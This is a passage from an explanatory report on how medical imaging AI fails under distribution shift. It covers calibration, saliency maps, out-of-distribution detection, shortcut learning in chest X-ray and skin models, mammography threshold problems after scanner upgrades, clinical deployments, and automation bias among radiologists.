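The Stanford data produced temperatures below 1, which raise confidence in every answer, right or wrong, so the increases in the middle column were inevitable. The correction brought no consistent improvement in calibration to offset these increases, which is the more informative result.

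Calibration does not always get worse at a new hospital. Before scaling, ResNet's calibration error for effusion rose from 0.100 at Stanford to 0.181 in Boston, but its error for pneumothorax fell from 0.080 to 0.022. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pneumothorax was more common in Boston, and that this offset the network's low confidence. But the Stanford figures come from only 202 images, and with so few images per bin, chance alone can produce large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

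### Whether saliency maps reveal errors

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's score. Developers offer these maps as a safeguard, assuming that a doctor will notice when a network has used the wrong part of a scan.

Zhang and colleagues found a case where this would not work. The map highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of DenseNet's 18 most confident correct detections of pneumothorax in Boston, and in all eight of its most confident false alarms. The sample is small, and the researchers judged the maps by eye.

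Chapagai and colleagues tested the assumption on a much larger scale. They trained the DenseNet described earlier and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. Each network made 303,768 decisions, each about one finding in one X-ray, on images from NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. Depending on the network and the site, 47% to 66% of the flags were wrong.

Their main type of map, Grad-CAM, adds up the grids in a network's late layers that record where various patterns appear in the image. It weights each grid by its influence on the score and keeps only the positive values of the sum. To measure how plausible a map was, the researchers divided the chest's share of the highlighting by its share of the image. A value of 1 means the highlighting was as dense on the chest as elsewhere.

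If plausible maps accompanied correct flags, correct flags would tend to have higher values than wrong ones. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag from the DenseNet had a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The second row gives the same probability for confidence, measured as the distance between the network's score and the cut-off for a flag.

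| Signal | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

The maps did not help identify wrong flags at NIH and Stanford. They helped somewhat in Hanoi, but less than confidence did. Much of that help came from differences between findings, since the maps barely separated correct from wrong flags for the same finding.

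The researchers also built an error detector from confidence measures, tuned it at NIH, and tested whether adding the maps improved it. At NIH, flags with highlighting concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong at a given level of confidence, so the detector treated such highlighting as a sign of error. In Hanoi the relationship was reversed, and adding the maps lowered the DenseNet detector's AUC by 0.023. The results rule out an AUC gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. Retuning with local labels did not improve detection of wrong flags, but it modestly improved detection of missed findings at Stanford and, with the DenseNet, in Hanoi.

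This is probably because a false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so its map highlights the chest too. In the DenseNet, the values of the full map, including the negative ones, also add up to a fixed multiple of the score minus a constant. The map therefore shows where the evidence for a flag lies, but it isn't independent evidence that the flag is correct. The study did not test whether radiologists could learn more from the maps than this one measure captures.

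### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to screen images before trusting the classifier. A detector gives each image a familiarity score and rejects those below a threshold, which might be set so that 95% of familiar images pass. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a version that uses the classifier's confidence as the score.

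How well a confidence threshold rejects unfamiliar images depends on what the images look like. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, Hein and colleagues' network for handwritten digits accepted only 0.3% of grey photographs of animals and vehicles, but 37% of handwritten letters. Their CIFAR-10 network accepted 78% of house-number images.

Generative models can also fail to detect unfamiliar images, even though they learn the distribution of images, P(x), instead of choosing among classes. A detector could use such a model to reject images with low likelihood. But *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

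A generative model's likelihood for an image can be expressed as the average number of bits needed to encode each pixel value, with fewer bits meaning a higher likelihood. Glow, a model trained on CIFAR-10, needed 3.46 bits for new images from that dataset, 2.39 for images of house numbers and only 0.59 for images of a single uniform colour. A detector based on these likelihoods would therefore accept a blank square more readily than a photograph of a dog. Two other types of generative model also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers, and averaging five Glow models did not help.

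A model can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to the images it was trained on. Suppose it treats the 3,072 values in a small colour picture as independent, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each value x lowers the log-likelihood by x²/2, which averages 0.5 on the training images. For new images with the same mean but a variance of 0.8, the average is only 0.4. Over the whole picture, their log-likelihood is therefore about 307 higher on average, even if they show something completely different.

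Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, but their pixel values vary less. Nalisnick and colleagues used an approximation to show that these statistics are enough to explain the result for a simplified version of Glow. They also note that other scores and training methods can make generative models better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Training on familiar data alone also limits what any detector can learn. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024, extending a 2022 paper) studies algorithms that train only on familiar examples but must return a rule that classifies familiar inputs and rejects unfamiliar ones. It defines detection as learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the rule's expected loss approaches the best its set of rules allows, at a guaranteed rate for every pair of familiar and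 unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can follow any pair of distributions, no algorithm can always learn from the training data which inputs to reject. One reason is that the two distributions may overlap. Suppose a certain kind of scan makes up 10% of familiar scans and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of incoming scans are unfamiliar, the detector should accept this kind, but if 90% are, it should reject it. The training data contain no information about the proportion of incoming scans that will be unfamiliar.

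Fang and colleagues proved that detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible to learn even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. The proof applies when the set of available rules has limited flexibility and the range of possible inputs is large enough, under mild further conditions. Intuitively, an image unlike any training example may be a rare familiar case or an unfamiliar one, and a limited sample isn't always enough to tell which.

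The theorems rule out a universal detector, but not one for a narrower purpose. For example, detection is learnable if there are finitely many familiar distributions, the inputs are bounded, and, for each familiar distribution, a single rule can be nearly the best at both classifying familiar inputs and rejecting every unfamiliar distribution under consideration. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability that does not require one guarantee to hold uniformly across all cases.

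### What abstaining gains and costs

A system can also abstain, which means it withholds its least confident answers and leaves those cases to a person. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the share that were wrong by at least 6 percentage points at every site.

In Hanoi, the DenseNet flagged 1,160 findings, of which 656 were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered the share of wrong flags from 56.6% to 42.1%. This removed about 412 wrong flags, but also about 168 correct ones. Unless a radiologist spends time reviewing the 580 withheld flags, those 168 real findings would go unflagged.

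Withholding doubtful flags cannot recover findings that a network never flagged, such as 120 of the 121 cases of edema at Stanford. Reviewing scores just below the cut-off would recover some of them, since missed findings tend to score closer to the cut-off than healthy cases do. But the DenseNet left 5,280 of its 5,760 decisions at Stanford unflagged, so reviewing even the tenth closest to the cut-off would add 528 decisions, more than the 480 it flagged.

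A confidence threshold chosen at one hospital also does not guarantee the same error rate or workload at another. If the lesion-and-mark model abstains whenever its confidence is below 90%, it classifies 77% of scans at the training hospital and gets 1.3% of those wrong. At the hospital where the mark is uninformative, it classifies only 50% of scans and gets 20% of those wrong. Abstaining still helps there, since the model would get half of all scans wrong if it never abstained, but the 20% error rate is about fifteen times what the reported confidence implies.

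Ovadia and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences. The networks were about 80% accurate on new sequences from those classes. The researchers then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes, for which every available answer was wrong. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct.

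## Scan readers that learn the hospital instead of the disease

Real networks have behaved much as in the invented example of a scanner mark that predicts disease at one hospital but not at the next. One network that detected pneumonia scored far better on images pooled from two hospitals than on images from either hospital alone.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained separate DenseNet-121 models on NIH images, Mount Sinai images, and both together, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia on images not used in training.

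| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Zech and colleagues compared internal and external results five times, and the external AUC was significantly worse in only three of the comparisons. The NIH network did worse at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai network did worse at NIH, and the network trained on both did worse in Indiana. The two networks trained at a single hospital also scored lower in Indiana than at their own hospitals, but chance could explain those differences. Only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop in performance.

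The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images. The pooled score could exceed both because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The program that labelled them also counted pneumonia when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

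With such a large difference, a rule that ignores the lungs can do well. One such rule gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low one. Its AUC is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive X-ray scores higher, counting ties as half. Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 positive X-rays (91.5%), and NIH supplied 110,767 of the 138,648 negative ones (79.9%). Multiplying the hospitals' shares of positive and negative X-rays gives the proportion of pairs from each combination of hospitals.

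| Positive X-ray from | Negative X-ray from | Share of pairs | Result of the hospital rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | Right |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | Tie |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | Tie |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | Wrong |

AUC = 0.731 + ½(0.184 + 0.068) = 0.857

Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on their test images, where the proportions differed slightly, and it scored 0.861.

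The same table can account for the network's 0.931. Suppose a model ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and ranks the X-rays within each hospital as well as the network trained on both did. Its AUC would be:

0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 = 0.929

The close match doesn't prove that the network worked this way, but the network could have reached its high pooled score without reading lungs any better than the networks trained at one hospital. Pooling didn't make it worse in Indiana, where its score of 0.815 was the highest of the three, though with wide uncertainty. The danger was that a developer who had only the pooled result would have expected 0.931 there.

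### Changing only the prevalence

To test whether networks exploit a difference in prevalence, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how the cases were split between the hospitals. The third column of the table gives the result of the calculation above for each set, and the last two give the AUC of a network trained on that set.

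| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network, both hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the training hospitals had equal disease rates, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the training hospitals. The more the rates differed, the higher it scored on the training hospitals' images, but its Indiana scores didn't improve. They seemed to get worse with unequal rates, though there were so few cases that the 95% intervals overlap. The evidence that unequal rates inflate scores at the training hospitals is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lower scores elsewhere.

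A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can identify the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai X-rays and 95.6% of Indiana X-rays. It relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left or right, but could also identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per X-ray were individually enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

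The same problem can arise inside one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so the department was a clue to the diagnosis. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white inverted. The researchers discovered this only when they looked through the images.

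### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, many research groups built training sets by taking X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another. The source of an image therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, like a mark that agrees with the label 100% of the time in the lesion-and-mark example.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a training set of this kind by combining a repository of COVID-19 images, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, with older NIH X-rays. They built a second set from two Spanish collections, which they expected to contain fewer differences unrelated to disease because both came from the same region and research team.

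In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues set the harder task of telling COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia. They cropped each image to the area around the lungs to remove letters and dates near the edges. The table gives the AUC for both studies. DeGrave and colleagues' figures come from the version in DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024).

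| Study | Source of COVID-19 images | Source of other images | AUC, same sources | AUC, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeGrave and colleagues | Online repository | NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| DeGrave and colleagues | Spain | Spain | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | Germany | NIH | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | Spain | Spain | 0.96 | 0.63 |

Ben Ahmed and colleagues argue that the perfect score was a warning sign, because no method is likely to separate COVID-19 from other pneumonia perfectly by the state of the lungs. The score of 0.38 was worse than chance, since the network ranked the wrong patient higher in 62% of pairs. This suggests that some feature it had learned to associate with COVID-19 was more common in the new pneumonia images.

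Age could be one such feature. In about a dozen of the earlier papers that Ben Ahmed and colleagues reviewed, the images without COVID-19 came from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were on average over 40. A network could score well on those data by recognising a small ribcage.

DeGrave and colleagues did more to identify what their networks used, after ruling out some other explanations for the lower scores. Scores also fell with nine other network designs and some much simpler models. They still fell when the researchers counted X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so differences in labelling were not the main cause.

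They then made saliency maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but often the left-right markers, the edges of the image and the shoulders. They also trained a generative network to redraw COVID-19 X-rays to pass as negative, and negative ones to pass as COVID-19. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the markers and the brightness of the borders.

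To confirm what the maps suggested, the researchers swapped the left-right markers between one COVID-positive and one COVID-negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive patient, it fell only from 99.99% to 98.8%, so other features were still enough for a confident answer. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect in either image. The researchers confirmed the result on a larger sample of X-rays.

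Another likely shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam. In the dataset with NIH images, 40% of the NIH images were anteroposterior, compared with 26% of those in the COVID-19 repository. In the Spanish dataset, 5% of the general collection and 58% of the COVID-19 collection were anteroposterior. The correlation a network learned from one dataset would therefore be reversed in the other.

DeGrave and colleagues cropped the X-rays to the central 75%, which removed the text markers, and retrained the networks, but the scores on new sources didn't improve. They suggest that the networks switched to other shortcuts. They also trained networks on a third dataset, in which the positive and negative X-rays came from the same hospitals over the same period. This dataset had about a twentieth as many images as the Spanish one, but it raised the AUC on new sources from 0.70 to 0.80. This is good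 evidence that taking positive and negative X-rays from different sources had caused part of the drop in performance.

A later paper, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, describes networks that look for such differences in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic network on it. Each one checks for a single kind of shortcut. If a network that responds only to sharpness can separate the positive images from the negative ones, a diagnostic network could use sharpness as a shortcut. The tests found differences in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method can find only the shortcuts that someone has thought to test for.

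In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed early-pandemic studies that used chest X-rays or CT scans to detect COVID-19 or predict its course. Of the 2,212 studies they found, 62 passed their quality screening. They judged that none of the models in those 62 studies was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, biased data or both. They did not measure how often networks use shortcuts.

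### Shortcuts that an external test can miss

A shortcut can also work at a new hospital where researchers test the network. In both of DeGrave and colleagues' datasets, a higher proportion of men than women had COVID-19. Their networks could be retrained to identify a patient's sex with an AUC of at least 0.98, or the direction of the X-ray beam with an AUC of at least 0.94, even on X-rays from new sources. If a COVID-19 detector uses sex as a clue, that clue will still help at any hospital where men are more likely than women to be infected. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease, even though an AUC of 0.76 on new sources might look like a modest success.

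Routine medical care can create correlations that are nearly the same at every hospital. Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax (air around the lung) by inserting a tube called a chest drain. An X-ray with a drain is therefore likely to show a pneumothorax that doctors have already found.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH collection. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no drain. He then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found that 80% had one. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without, a difference that the overall AUC of 0.87 did not show.

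This matters because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless. In an emergency department, where a network might be most useful, patients arrive without drains. A test on another hospital's archive might not reveal the problem, since many of the pneumothorax cases there would have drains too.

The radiologist had to recognise a pattern in the errors to make his discovery. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find such groups automatically, by clustering the pneumothorax cases according to the network's internal features. In the cluster with few errors, 84% of cases had drains, compared with 17% in the cluster with many errors. But the method did not reliably find the known groups in a collection of bone X-rays, and a person still had to work out what the cases in each cluster had in common.

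Poor results in a subgroup don't always come from a shortcut. In the same study, a hip fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which were rare and hard to see. The drain result is also ambiguous, because cases with drains might have been easier to see for other reasons. To isolate the effect of the drain, researchers would need images of the same patient with and without the drain but otherwise identical.

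### Ink and scale bars on skin images

Doctors often outline suspicious moles with violet surgical ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how this ink affected a melanoma detector approved as a medical device in Europe, comparing the detector's scores for the same moles before and after marking. The ink raised the scores, and the false-positive rate for harmless moles rose by about 40%.

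The moles were the same, so the ink must have caused the change. The comparison can't show why the network responded to ink, but a natural explanation is that its training images contained more ink around melanomas, as in D'Amour and colleagues' skin-cancer example.

The scale bars that some cameras add to images can have an even larger effect. A study summarised by Physician's Weekly added different scale bars to pictures of moles. Four of the designs reduced a network's specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network flagged every harmless mole as melanoma. Sensitivity hardly changed, so testing the network only on pictures of melanomas would not have revealed the problem.

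### Race and sex in scans

Networks can also detect patient characteristics that doctors don't see in a scan. DeGrave describes research in which networks predicted patients' race from several kinds of radiological image, which he had not known any physician to do. The researchers checked possible confounders but found no clear explanation. Other networks can identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which is hard for eye doctors. A follow-up study measured retinal features that differ between the sexes, but these could explain only part of the networks' accuracy.

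Because networks can predict race from scans, deleting race from the patient's record would not keep it from a diagnostic network. If race correlated with the diagnosis at the training hospital, the network could use it the same way it could use a scanner mark. The ability to predict race does not, however, show that a diagnostic network uses it.

Accuracy can also differ between groups even if the network does not recognise the group. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax detectors performed differently for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) investigated whether chest drains were responsible, since the share of patients with drains differed by sex. With the natural mix of drains in a Stanford collection, the difference in AUC between men and women was statistically significant (p < 0.001). When the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both groups,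 the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1).

A non-significant result doesn't prove that the gap disappeared, but it supports the study's conclusion that drains caused much of it. If drains did cause it, the gap between groups can change from hospital to hospital with local treatment habits. A network that is equally accurate for men and women at a hospital where both have drains equally often might not be at a hospital where one group has them more often.

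### Scanners and lucky splits

A network can perform worse at a new hospital even if it hasn't learned a shortcut. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, tried to separate the effect of the hospital from that of the X-ray machine. They trained a network to detect COVID-19 using 300 X-rays from a Fujifilm machine at one Spanish hospital. Then they tested it on 94 images from the same machine and 94 from each of three machines at another hospital. The table shows how far the AUC fell below its value at the first hospital.

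| Machine at the second hospital | Fall in AUC |
|---|---|
| Same Fujifilm model | 0.098 |
| Carestream | 0.189 |
| General Electric | 0.335 |

On the General Electric images, the network did no better than guessing. The researchers attribute the extra losses to differences in how the machines produce an image. The Carestream and Fujifilm machines process images differently, but both convert X-rays into pixel values on a logarithmic scale. The General Electric machine uses a linear scale, which the researchers consider the main obstacle. It also processes images in its own way, so the experiment can't show that the scale alone caused the last part of the loss.

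Saliency maps for this network highlighted the cloudy areas that COVID-19 causes in the lungs. If the maps are accurate, the network was using signs of disease and still failed when a different machine changed how those signs looked.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains why such failures can be hard to find. Hospitals usually check performance by grouping patients by recorded traits such as age and sex, but the records may not include the image property that causes the errors. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs can miss subtle differences between imaging machines that reduce accuracy. Grouping images by a network's internal features, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did, can also fail, because training tends to make networks discard variation that is irrelevant to the label.

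Chance sometimes accounts for part of the apparent loss in performance. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a COVID-19 detector whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on new patients from the same Chicago hospital. They had prepared both sets of images the same way, and had found in earlier work that differences in age, sex, vaccination, severity of illness, equipment and date could not explain the fall.

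They then retrained the network on 200 random resamplings of its original training data. The average AUC was 0.71 on the original test patients and 0.66 on the new ones, so a gap of 0.05 remained. None of the 200 networks matched the original network's 0.76, so the team concluded that a lucky split of the data may have inflated the first result. But the resampling could pick the same patient more than once, so each network trained on fewer different patients than the original, which may also have lowered the scores.

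AUC fell by about 0.1 in both studies, after a change of hospital in one and a change of patients within one hospital in the other, so we can't identify the cause of such a drop from its size alone.

### Models that read both images and text

Most of the networks above learned from labelled scans to recognise a fixed list of findings. Vision-language models instead take an image and written instructions, and answer in words. Some are general-purpose, while developers have trained others further for medicine.

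*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested both types on chest X-rays. As with the pneumothorax detector, overall accuracy hid very poor results on part of the data, in this case particular findings. Because labels taken from reports can be wrong, the study repeated its main test on a dataset in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax. When comparing demographic groups, it gave each group the same mix of findings and labels so that a model would not seem biased against a group merely because that group had more of the difficult cases.

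Such a test can show that a model is unreliable for a certain finding, but not how much accuracy it loses on unfamiliar scans. To measure that loss, researchers need to know which scans the model was trained on. The NIH X-rays have been public since 2017, so if a model was trained on material from the web, its training data may include them. Unless the developer discloses that data, researchers need scans that have never been public to be sure that a test is external.

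## Medical imaging systems in clinics, and what is known of harm to patients

Most of the failures described above occurred on archived scans, so they did not affect any patient's care. Showing that such a failure injured a patient takes much more evidence than showing that it occurred. The table sorts the known cases by how close the evidence comes to showing injury.

| What the evidence shows | Cases |
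|---|---|
| Error on stored images: the system misreads scans from an archive | The chest X-ray and skin studies above; breast screening in Scotland |
| Error in a working clinic: the system gives a wrong result, or none, for patients as they arrive | Eye screening in Thailand; breast screening in London; fetal ultrasound software (alleged) |
| Injury to a patient: somebody came to harm in care that used the system | Reports to the US regulator, including two deaths; the TruDi surgical navigation system (its owner denies that the AI played a part) |
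| Injury traced to distribution shift: the harm followed from an error that the system made because its input was unlike its training data | None found |

As of October 2026, no inquiry, court ruling or peer-reviewed report appears to have traced a patient's injury to the use of an imaging model on inputs unlike its training data. This is only weak evidence that no such injury has happened, because these injuries would be very hard to recognise.

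### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't caught early. Thailand has only about 200 retina specialists for around 4.5 million patients. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, who can take up to ten weeks to reply. Google developed a deep-learning system that could answer in less than ten minutes and had an accuracy above 90% in earlier tests. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how the system worked in practice, based on observations and interviews with nurses at eleven Thai clinics.

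The developers had trained the system on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician, a trade magazine, reports a rejection rate of 8% to 39%.

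When the system rejected an image, it was abstaining rather than giving a wrong diagnosis, but the patient then had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Patients who couldn't take time off work or had no car might never go, and a case of eye disease could then go untreated.

Slow internet connections, a problem unrelated to distribution shift, also slowed screening at several clinics because the software sent each image to a remote computer. One nurse recalled screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

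A larger study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same images. Its specificity was 95.4%, and theirs was 95.5%.

The specialists reviewed every image as a safeguard, so they could catch cases the system missed. The study also excluded patients whose eyes nobody could photograph. Of the patients included, 31.5% were referred, either because they had signs of disease or because their images were unreadable. Together, the two studies suggest that the main difficulty in Thailand was getting usable images rather than reading them.

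### When the X-ray machine's software changes

Good-quality images can also cause errors, as happened with mammograms (breast X-rays). In UK breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and the service recalls the woman for more tests if the image looks suspicious.

Mia, a commercial program, gives each woman's mammogram a score from 0 to 1 and recommends recall at 0.1117 or above. Researchers ran it on stored mammograms from 55,916 women screened in north-east Scotland between 2016 and 2019. It would have recalled 26,671 of them (47.7%), while the screening service had recalled 2,774 (5.0%). The AUC was 0.95, so Mia ranked the women well and the threshold was the problem. Mia's maker had calibrated it on an older X-ray machine and had not evaluated it on the X-ray model used in Scotland, which came from the same manufacturer.

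The maker then used some of the local data to choose a higher threshold, which revealed a second problem. On four of the service's five X-ray machines, the share of women that Mia would have recalled suddenly jumped, at different times on different machines. The jumps coincided with an upgrade to the machines' software. Mia's monthly recall rate was 8.3% to 13.2% before the upgrade and 23.8% to 38.6% after it, although nobody had changed Mia. The first human reader's monthly rate was 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and 2.5% to 7.9% after it.

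This is unusually good evidence that the upgrade caused the jumps, because a change in the women attending or a seasonal effect would probably have produced jumps on every machine at the same time. The data don't show which change in the images affected Mia's results, since the upgrade altered several things at once.

Mia did much better with separate thresholds for the old and new software. The table gives the results for 45,444 screens that the maker had not used to set the thresholds. These screens included 303 cancers found by routine screening.

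| Reader | Cancers detected | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 298 | 48.3% |
| Mia, new thresholds | 277 | 13.0% |
| First human reader | 261 | 5.4% |

Mia was run only on stored images, so it caused no unnecessary recalls of women in Scotland. The nearest thing to a live test came later, in London. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's mammography system was connected to 12 screening sites in 2023. The system read mammograms from 9,266 women as the images came in, but nobody used its results in the women's care.

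After about two weeks, the team saw that the system was recalling far more women than intended, so they raised its threshold. The table shows the recall rates at the two screening services that ran the sites.

| Service and period | AI | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
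| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

As in Scotland, the system still ranked the images well, with an AUC of 0.98 on both stored and live mammograms. The team had set the original threshold using mammograms from 2016 and attributes the excess recalls to a distribution shift between then and 2023. The human readers' results had also changed, so the machines may not account for all of the shift. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that distribution shift causes errors in working clinics.

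On the stored mammograms in the same study, Google's system recalled 10.9% of women X-rayed on a Hologic Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Scotland, but only 6.3% of those X-rayed on the older Lorad Selenia. Programs from two companies therefore had trouble with the same newer machine.

Other services could have similar problems. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) covered 498 X-ray systems, which are most of the systems in the UK breast screening programme, and found that software versions, processing settings and radiation doses varied. The audit did not measure how well any AI program reads the images.

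### Doctors who accept a wrong suggestion

Most imaging software advises a doctor, who is supposed to notice when the advice is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes that check less reliable.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the average share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

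| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists did far worse when the suggestion was wrong, and experience only partly protected them. When the suggested rating was too high, the inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow it. The experiment did not include reading without AI, as the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging notes. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult anyway, so the gap between the columns may overstate the effect of the suggestions.

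These figures allow a rough estimate of how distribution shift could affect doctors' own accuracy. Suppose a program's suggestions are correct 90% of the time at one hospital and 70% at another, and radiologists respond to them as they did in the experiment. Accuracy would fall from 74% to 62% for inexperienced radiologists and from 79% to 71% for very experienced ones. In practice, radiologists who noticed many bad suggestions might stop trusting them, which would reduce the loss.

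AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that a mammogram was normal. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so an incorrect suggestion of this kind may affect where radiologists look as well as what they conclude.

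The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that keeping a human "in the loop" isn't enough. Both mammography experiments support this, but they measured how radiologists rated test cases, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

### Injuries reported to the US regulator

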